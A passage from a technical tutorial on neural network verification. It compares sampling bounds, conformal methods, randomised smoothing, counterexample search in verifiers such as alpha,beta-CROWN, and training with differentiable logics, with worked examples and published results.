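If 0.1% of the inputs in the set violate the property, 3,000 independent random samples have about a 5% chance of missing every violation. Finding no violations in 3,000 samples therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the violating fraction is below about 0.1%. In general, n samples without a violation give an upper bound of about 3/n at the same confidence, so showing that violations make up less than one millionth of the set takes about three million such samples.

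The bound doesn't exclude a violation. At ε = 0.5002, the strip of violations in the small network's box covers 0.02% of the area, and a set of 3,000 random samples misses it entirely 55% of the time.

The number of samples needed doesn't depend on the size of the network or its number of inputs, which makes the method attractive for large models. But with many inputs, an attack can be very easy even when only a tiny fraction of the box violates the property. One FGSM step can shift the earlier linear score for 784-pixel images by 19.6, so it produces a violation if the margin at the reference image is 10. Yet by a standard inequality for sums of random numbers, fewer than one in 10⁴⁴ points in the box are then violations, so no practical number of samples would find one.

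Sampling estimates how often random noise causes a failure, provided that the samples resemble the real noise. If a camera's errors are larger at the edges of the image, the samples need larger errors there too. A bound on the failure rate under uniform noise is not reliable for any other kind of noise.

The tester also has to fix the number of samples in advance, because repeating the test until it gives a clean run makes the stated confidence meaningless. Testing many properties takes more samples for each one. To be 95% confident that the bounds for 100 properties are all correct, a tester can allow each bound a 0.05% chance of error, which takes about 7,600 clean samples per property instead of 3,000.

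### Conformal methods

Conformal prediction uses random samples to predict the range of a new output. The tester draws n inputs, records one number for each, such as y1, and sorts the numbers. The number for a new input drawn the same way is equally likely to fall into any of the n + 1 gaps in the sorted list, so the chance that it is at most the k-th smallest is at least k/(n + 1).

If we sample 999 random inputs, the value of y1 for a new random input will be at most the 990th smallest sampled value with probability at least 99%. On the small network at ε = 0.505, that sampled value is typically about 0.99. The property requires y1 to stay below 1, so a new random input will satisfy it with probability at least 99%. The true probability is 99.5%, and the property is false because the other 0.5% of inputs violate it.

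The 99% is an average over both the recorded samples and the new input. An unlucky set of samples can give a limit that holds for fewer than 99% of new inputs. A tester who needs assurance about the limit computed from a particular set of samples has to use a more conservative limit.

Conformal methods are convenient for networks with many numerical outputs because they give a range for each quantity of interest without analysing the network's layers. According to Ladner and colleagues, both NNV and n2v include such a method, and NNV's developers added theirs because it scales better to large networks and inputs. They acknowledge that its guarantees are only probabilistic. If either tool used its conformal method in the competition, some of its UNSAT answers weren't proofs.

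### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses sampling to obtain a guarantee for every input within some distance of a given input x. It replaces the classifier f with a smoothed classifier g. To classify x, g makes many copies of x, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, runs f on the noisy copies and returns the most common class.

Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common class, and pB the probability of the next most common. In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved that g returns the same class for every input within the Euclidean radius

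R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With two classes, pB is 1 − pA and the radius simplifies to σ·Φ⁻¹(pA).

The formula works because moving x by a distance r also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. The clouds before and after the move overlap, which limits how quickly the probability of a class can fall. A class with probability pA at x still has a probability of at least

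Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ)

at the new input. With two classes, the class wins as long as this stays above one half, which is true whenever r is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(pA). The argument doesn't depend on the network's layers, so it applies to any classifier.

On the small network with σ = 0.25, about 97.5% of noisy copies of (0, 0) get class 0. Since Φ⁻¹(0.975) is 1.96, the radius is about 0.49. A tester usually has to estimate the probability pA. If 25 of 1,000 noisy copies get class 1, the tester can say with 95% confidence that pA is at least 96.5%, which lowers the radius to about 0.45.

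The certified radius grows slowly with the number of samples. If 1,000 noisy copies of an input all get the same class, the radius is 2.75·σ at 95% confidence, and it rises to only 4.01·σ if 100,000 copies all do.

The certificate covers g but not f on its own, so the deployed system has to use g. Each prediction takes many runs of f. These runs are random, so the system can occasionally return the wrong class when the vote is close.

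Smoothing also suits Euclidean distance much better than pixel boxes. For a CIFAR-10 image, the corners of the box at ε = 8/255 are a Euclidean distance of 1.74 from the centre. To cover the whole box with σ = 0.5, f would have to give the same class to 99.975% of noisy copies. Few classifiers could be that consistent, because the noise has a standard deviation of half the full brightness range. At ε = 2/255 the corners are only 0.43 away, and with σ = 0.25 f would have to give the same class to about 96% of noisy copies.

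### Large models and language

Proof methods are still far from handling large language models. The two vision transformers in the competition have two and three layers, and their designers simplified them to make verification feasible. A language model with seven billion parameters is about 90,000 times larger. NeuralSAT's developers have begun work on bounds for GPT models, but none of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe involves proving a property of a model that generates text.

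Language models are also hard to search because they read tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and nothing lies between two tokens. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, so a gradient exists, but a gradient step usually produces a list that matches no token. Switching to the nearest token can undo the violation. Practical searches therefore use the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens, then run the model on each one.

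Some sets of discrete inputs are small enough to test completely. Suppose a property allows one word in a 20-word sentence to change to any of 50,000 tokens. Running the model on all of the roughly one million possible sentences shows whether the property holds, without computing any bounds, provided the model is deterministic. If every word may change to any of five synonyms, there are 6²⁰ sentences, or about 4 × 10¹⁵, which is too many to test. A verifier can instead enclose the synonyms' embeddings in a box, with the same drawback as the boxes in safeNLP.

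The postcondition is harder to write as well. A tester can check "the next token is not X" by comparing scores, but would need a specification network to judge whether "the answer contains no dangerous medical advice" holds. An answer of 200 tokens also takes 200 runs of the model, each depending on the tokens already produced.

Sampling avoids most of these difficulties because it needs only prompts and a way to judge the answers. If 3,000 random prompts from real users produce no dangerous answer, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of such prompts would. A service that receives a million similar prompts a day could still give nearly 1,000 dangerous answers daily. The estimate also doesn't apply to attackers, because they don't choose prompts at random.

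Gaussian noise can't be meaningfully added to discrete tokens, so some versions of smoothing delete or hide words at random instead. Their guarantees hold only if the attacker changes no more than a certain number of words. These methods work for classifiers, where the system can take a vote over its predictions for the altered copies, but they are harder to apply to long answers that differ in wording.

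### Choosing a method

| Question | Suitable method | What to keep in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone find a violation? | PGD with several starts | finding none proves nothing |
| The same, when gradients are missing or useless | sampling followed by gradient-free search | becomes slow with thousands of inputs |
| Which of many properties are easy to settle? | PGD, then cheap bounds | leaves a list of undecided cases |
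| Does a critical property hold for every permitted input? | a sound and complete verifier | may time out, and rounding may need separate treatment |
| Which training method gives networks that are easier to certify? | a verifier with a short time limit | certified accuracy also depends on the verifier |
| How often does random noise cause a failure? | random sampling | the samples must match the real noise |
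| What range will a new output probably fall in? | a conformal method | rare outputs can lie outside the range |
| Can a large classifier have a guaranteed radius? | randomised smoothing | the guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier |
| Does a language model behave correctly for a short list of allowed changes? | running every input | the list grows exponentially with the number of changed words |

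## Using counterexample search inside verifiers and in training

Most verifiers also search for violations, because a single violation disproves the property. Bounds from a proof attempt can rule out some wrong classes before a search starts. Violations found by a search can also serve as training examples for a more robust network.

### The sequence in α,β-CROWN

In its usual configuration, α,β-CROWN works in three steps:

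1. Run PGD on the whole perturbation set, and stop if it finds a violation.
2. Compute quick bounds by linear relaxation, and stop if they prove a positive margin against every rival class.
3. Run branch and bound, with further searches for violations along the way, until every part is proved, a violation appears or time runs out.

In the tutorial by Li and colleagues, the possible verdicts are "verified", "falsified" and "unknown". On the small network, the step that settles the property depends on ε.

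| ε | PGD | Quick bound on the margin | Branch and bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | lowest margin 0.4 | at least 0.1 | not needed | verified |
| 0.4 | lowest margin 0.2 | at least −0.2 | at least 0.2 in each of three parts | verified |
| 0.6 | violation | not needed | not needed | falsified |

If time ran out at ε = 0.4 before the first split, the verdict would be "unknown", even though the property holds.

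*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) presents branch and bound as a loop that searches for a violation before bounding each part of the perturbation set. The search covers the whole set, not just the current part.

Searching the whole set makes sense when the verifier splits on ReLUs, because it is hard to project onto the inputs that satisfy a condition such as "this ReLU is inactive" in a deep network, and because a violation outside the current part still refutes the property. When the verifier splits the inputs, each part is a smaller box that PGD can search as usual.

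Searching smaller boxes can expose violations that the first search missed. The strip hidden in the small network around x1 = −0.3 is 0.002 wide and fills 0.25% of the box at ε = 0.4. The verifier discards each box it proves free of violations, so the splitting concentrates around the strip. When the remaining box is 0.008 wide, the strip fills a quarter of it, and a few random starts are likely to land in the strip.

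Even complete verifiers return "unknown" when they reach a time limit set by the user. De Palma and colleagues show why this result should be kept separate from "falsified". They use a verifier to find which inputs of a classifier can change without affecting its answer. In an example with nine medical measurements, the verifier times out on the seventh. The standard method treats this like a violation and holds the seventh measurement fixed in later queries. Their method records it as unknown and lets it vary in those queries. The verifier then finds a violation involving the eighth measurement, which the standard method had classed as harmless.

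### Trying the likeliest wrong class first

To prove that a ten-class network is robust, a verifier must rule out all nine wrong classes, but a violation for any one of them is enough to refute robustness. Guo, Wan and colleagues proposed checking the nine classes separately, starting with the one most likely to contain a violation (*Eager Falsification for Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, 2021).

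To choose the order, they first compute guaranteed bounds on every score over the whole perturbation set. The "label affinity" of a wrong class is then

upper bound on the wrong class's score − lower bound on the correct class's score.

If this is negative, the wrong class can never win and the program drops it. The program tries the remaining classes from highest affinity to lowest.

In the earlier example, the scores are y0 = 2.0, y1 = 1.5 + x and y2 = 0.3 − 4x, for x between −0.45 and 0.45. The score y1 never exceeds 1.95, so class 1 has an affinity of −0.05 and is ruled out. The score y2 can reach 2.1, so class 2 has an affinity of 0.1, and the verifier checks only this class, which contains all the violations. Ranking the classes by their scores at the reference input would have put class 1 first.

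Guo and colleagues tested the order on six networks with 100 images of handwritten digits. Classes near the top of the list usually had violations more often than classes further down. But on one network at ε = 3 (in brightness steps), the fourth class had violations more often than the first. They attribute this to loose bounds.

The largest reported speed-up is 218-fold, for the verifier DeepZ on a convolutional network at ε = 5. DeepZ alone took 2,362 seconds for 100 images, while the new version took less than 11. The network was robust on all 100 images, so there were no violations to find early, and the whole gain came from dropping impossible classes. Neurify already dropped such classes, so its speed-up of up to 4.55-fold better measures how much the order contributes.

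The benefit disappears when ε is large, because most wrong classes then have violations and any order finds one quickly. On another convolutional network at ε = 25, sorting made DeepZ about 3% slower.

A tester who runs PGD once per rival class can use the same list. The tester can safely skip classes with negative affinity if the bounds are sound, and can use the list's order to choose which classes get the first restarts.

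### Why a failed attack doesn't guide the proof

When PGD finds no counterexample, the lowest margin it reaches is positive, and a verifier's lower bound can't rise above that margin. On the small network at ε = 0.4, PGD's lowest margin is 0.2 and the quick bound is −0.2, so the bound is at most 0.4 too low. But PGD's result doesn't show which ReLU causes the error, and a verifier needs this information to choose a good split.

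*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) gets a candidate counterexample from the relaxation. The relaxation produces a linear lower bound on the margin, and the method takes the point where this bound is lowest. If the bound is zero or below there but the real network satisfies the property, the point is a spurious counterexample.

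On the small network at ε = 0.4, the bound is 0.2 − x1, which is lowest wherever x1 = 0.4. The method sets inputs with zero weight, here x2, to the lower end of their range, so it picks (0.4, −0.4). The bound there is −0.2, while the real margin is 0.2. Comparing each ReLU's upper line with its real output shows where the difference comes from.

| Unit | Sum it receives | Upper line | Real output | Error |
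|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| h2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

All of the error comes from h1, so the verifier splits on it. In the part where h1 is active, the new bound is lowest at (0.4, 0.4). The error at that point comes from h2, so the verifier splits on h2 next.

In general, the method multiplies each ReLU's error by the size of its weight in the bound and splits on the ReLU with the largest product. It counts only errors from upper lines, because gradient ascent can already adjust the slopes of the lower lines, but only a split can improve an upper line.

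Splitting on the ReLU with the widest input range can give a worse split. Li and colleagues give an example of two ReLUs with equal weights, one with inputs between −2 and 18 and the other with inputs between −4 and 4. At the spurious counterexample, the inputs are 8 and 0 and the errors are 1 and 2, so the ReLU with the narrower range is the better choice.

They added the method to α,β-CROWN and compared it with two other rules for choosing splits. BaBSR estimates how much each split would improve the bound, and FSB tries out several splits before choosing one. The table gives the mean number of branches per property.

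| Network | BaBSR | Spurious counterexample | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 | 8 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 | 52,884 | 19,768 |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 | 48,757 | 34,936 |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911 | 996 | 651 |

The large improvement on the Deep network comes from a few hard properties, since the median property needed only one branch with BaBSR and none with the new method. On the Wide network, the new method needed no more branches than BaBSR on 83% of properties, but it did much worse on a few others. FSB always needed the fewest branches, but it takes longer to choose each one, and on the Deep network it was slower overall than the new method.

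The spurious counterexample may matter less than the title suggests. When Li and colleagues measured the errors at the centre of the domain instead, the mean on the Deep network rose only from 8 to 11. The choice of point mattered more on the Wide network, where the mean rose by about half. When they kept the spurious counterexample but replaced the weights from the relaxation with the real network's gradients, the mean on the Deep network rose to more than 310,000, so the gradients that PGD follows are a poor guide to splitting, even at a well-chosen point.

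### Training on violations

A tester who finds a violation often wants to repair the network. Adversarial training does this during training by solving two nested problems:

minimise over the weights: the average over the training images of (the maximum over inputs in the perturbation set of the loss).

PGD approximates the inner maximum by changing the input while the weights stay fixed. Ordinary gradient descent then changes the weights to lower the loss at the input PGD found.

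For example, in the small network, let y1 = w·(h1 + h2), where w is a trainable weight that starts at 1. Ordinary training on the reference input (0, 0) can't change w, because h1 and h2 are both zero there. At ε = 0.6, PGD finds the violation (0.6, 0), where y1 is 1.2·w. The loss max(y1 − y0, 0) is 0.2 there, and its slope with respect to w is 1.2. A gradient descent step with learning rate 0.2 lowers w to 0.76, so y1 can't exceed 0.912 anywhere in the box and the property holds.

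The repair can reduce accuracy. Suppose the correct class for (0.65, 0) is 1. The original network computes y1 = 1.3 and classifies the point correctly. After the repair, y1 is 0.988, and the network misclassifies the point as class 0.

Adversarial training can also fail because its search misses violations. If PGD starts in the flat quarter of the box, it finds no violation and w stays at 1. The loss at PGD's input is never higher than the true maximum, so reducing it to zero doesn't prove the property. The tester has to run a verifier on the new weights, and may have to train again if the verifier finds a violation. Casadio and colleagues call this loop the continuous verification cycle.

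Training with a logical loss extends the method to other properties. The objective becomes

α·(prediction loss at the original image) + β·(logical loss at the worst input found),

where a differentiable logic supplies the second loss and α and β set the balance between accuracy and the property.

### The 2022 experiment and its three measures

Casadio and colleagues' study, which appeared at a verification conference in 2022, defines three measures of how well a network satisfies a property across a dataset:

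- Constraint satisfaction is the share of images around which the property holds for every permitted input. Measuring it requires a verifier.
- Constraint security is the share of images for which an attack, here PGD, fails to find a violation.
- Constraint accuracy is the average share of random inputs around each image that satisfy the property.

For the small network's single reference input at ε = 0.51, constraint satisfaction is 0% because violations exist. Constraint accuracy is about 99% because violations fill only 1% of the box. Constraint security is 0% if PGD starts where it can reach a violation and 100% if it starts in the flat quarter. In their own experiments, Casadio and colleagues found constraint accuracies of 100% for standard robustness and over 98% for strong classification robustness. They considered these figures misleadingly high and didn't analyse them further.

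They used two datasets with ten classes each: Fashion-MNIST, which has 28-by-28-pixel images of clothing and shoes, and a set of German traffic sign images reduced to 48 by 48 grey pixels. The networks had one hidden layer of 100 ReLUs. For the proofs, they trained smaller versions with 30 ReLUs so that the verifier Marabou could handle them.

Casadio and colleagues trained one network for each dataset with ordinary cross-entropy loss. For the others, they added a DL2 loss, with a weight of 0.2, for strong classification robustness, standard robustness or Lipschitz robustness. All three constraints used ε = 0.1, with δ = 10 for standard robustness and L = 10 for Lipschitz robustness. They then measured constraint satisfaction on 200 test images from each dataset.

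| Dataset and property | Ordinary training | Strong classification | Standard | Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, classification | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 34.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, standard | 0.5% | 1.0% | 65.8% | 100.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Lipschitz | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs, classification | 0.5% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| Traffic signs, standard | 0% | 0% | 24.0% | 97.0% |
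| Traffic signs, Lipschitz | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Lipschitz training produced the most proofs of classification robustness and standard robustness, but no proofs of Lipschitz robustness. Lipschitz robustness is the stricter property here, because with L = 10 and ε = 0.1 it limits the change in the scores to 1, while standard robustness allows a change of 10. Casadio and colleagues also say that Lipschitz robustness is not yet feasible for verifiers such as Marabou, so the lack of proofs may be partly due to the verifier.

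The 100% for standard robustness also doesn't mean that the class stays correct for every image. Standard robustness allows every score to change by up to 10, which guarantees the class only when the margin at the reference image is above 20. Marabou could prove that the class stays correct for only 34% of the images. On traffic signs, the figures are 97% for standard robustness and 4.5% for the class staying correct.

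Training for strong classification barely helped, perhaps because the loss only required the correct class's raw score to exceed 0.52, so another class could still score higher.

On the larger networks, Lipschitz training changed accuracy only slightly, from 88.2% to 86.6% on Fashion-MNIST and from 92.4% to 93.1% on traffic signs. Adversarial training with cross-entropy lowered accuracy more, to 85.1% and 83.5%, but the table of proofs doesn't include it. Adding random nearby images to the training data made the small networks less robust under attack than ordinary training did. It made an 18-layer network more robust, though less so than training on a logical loss.

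### Did a lower loss lead to more proofs?

In *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024) trained networks with DL2 and several fuzzy logics. They found that training with a logic usually made it harder for attacks to violate the property, but the loss of accuracy varied widely.

| Property and dataset | Training | Accuracy | Constraint security |
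|---|---|---|---|
| Standard robustness, Fashion-MNIST | ordinary | 89.79% | 0.02% |
| | DL2 | 79.22% | 58.14% |
| | fuzzy logic | 75.23% | 86.89% |
| Groups of similar traffic signs | ordinary | 98.66% | 63.61% |
| | Łukasiewicz logic | 98.05% | 94.21% |
| Similar classes, CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 62.83% | 36.96% |
| | DL2 | 65.54% | 61.69% |
| | Łukasiewicz logic | 18.66% | 97.07% |

The last row shows how a network can satisfy a property without becoming useful. The property consists of implications such as "if the probability of cat is at least 0.1, then dog is at least as probable as frog". The network learned to give cat a low probability even when the image showed a cat, which makes the implication true. A tester should check how often the "if" part is true before trusting a high score.

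Flinkow and colleagues also tested whether a verifier could prove the property for networks with high constraint security. They trained small networks on handwritten digits to keep the correct class's raw score at or above 3 for ε = 0.4. PGD found no violations on the networks trained with DL2 or fuzzy logic, so both had a constraint security of 100%. They then ran Marabou on 500 images with a limit of 30 seconds each. At ε = 0.4, it proved 73 of the 356 properties it settled for the DL2 network (20.5%) and 27 of 293 for the fuzzy-logic network (9.2%). It proved none for the network with ordinary training. Accuracy was 93.07% with DL2, 94.87% with fuzzy logic and 96.50% with ordinary training.

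These percentages exclude queries that timed out. Of all 500 images, Marabou proved the property for 14.6% with the network trained using DL2 and 5.4% with the one trained using fuzzy logic. If every other query that finished ended in a violation, the DL2 network had violations that PGD had missed near 283 of the images, or 57%.

The 2026 experiments with quantitative linear logic help explain such gaps. Flinkow and colleagues attacked each network twice, first with the loss used to train it and then with the quantitative linear logic loss. The table gives their results for classification robustness on handwritten digits at ε = 0.2, averaged over five training runs.

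| Training | Accuracy | Not broken, own loss | Not broken, linear-logic loss | Proved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | – | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Product logic | 97.6% | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Smooth signal temporal logic | 97.7% | 68.5% | 8.2% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| DL2 | 97.1% | 70.4% | 23.1% | 10.4% | 26.4% |
| Quantitative linear logic | 96.1% | 67.7% | 67.8% | 46.0% | 30.0% |

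The second attack succeeded on almost every image against the network trained with product logic, even though that network looked the most robust when judged by its own loss. The first attack had therefore failed because its loss directed the search poorly. Quantitative linear logic led to far more proofs but lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. The proved share varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 23.2 points.

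These results don't show how much the logic adds to adversarial training with an ordinary loss, because the ordinary network had no adversarial training and the experiment didn't include one trained on PGD's inputs with plain cross-entropy. For this property, the quantitative linear logic loss at the hardness used here, p = 5, is cross-entropy with every score multiplied by five and the result divided by five.

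The logics are easier to compare on a simpler property, strong classification robustness. It contains a single inequality, so smooth signal temporal logic and quantitative linear logic translate it into the same loss. DL2's loss differs only in being zero once the property holds. At ε = 0.1 on handwritten digits, Marabou proved the property for 93.4% of images after training with either of the first two logics, and for 24.2% after training with DL2. Accuracy was almost identical, at 97.5% and 97.6%. Flinkow and colleagues suggest that the gap arises partly because DL2's loss is flat once the property holds, which gives PGD no gradient to follow.

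Training with quantitative linear logic also did well on a property that forbids confusing clothing with footwear. Marabou proved the property for 87.2% of images with p = 5 and 97.4% with p = 1, compared with 31.0% for DL2 and 19.0% for ordinary training. Accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.2% with p = 5 and to 84.4% with p = 1.

Training on a logical loss doesn't always increase the number of proofs. On photographs of dice, the property required the network to predict exactly one face from each opposite pair. Marabou proved this for 6.2% of images after ordinary training, 3.2% with DL2 and between 2.9% and 5.9% with the fuzzy logics. Quantitative linear logic reached 14.7%, but there were only 68 test images and the results varied widely between runs.

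A low training loss is therefore weak evidence that a verifier will prove the property. Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proven a bound connecting the two. A tester can get a better indication by attacking the network with a loss that wasn't used in training, such as the plain margin.

Both studies by Flinkow and colleagues found many more proofs at values of ε below the one used in training. For the 2024 network trained with DL2 at ε = 0.4, verification succeeded in 93% of cases at ε = 0.2, again leaving out timeouts. Training with quantitative linear logic at ε = 0.2 gave 88.2% at ε = 0.1. Training for a larger ε than the property requires may therefore help, although neither study directly compared this with training at the smaller ε.
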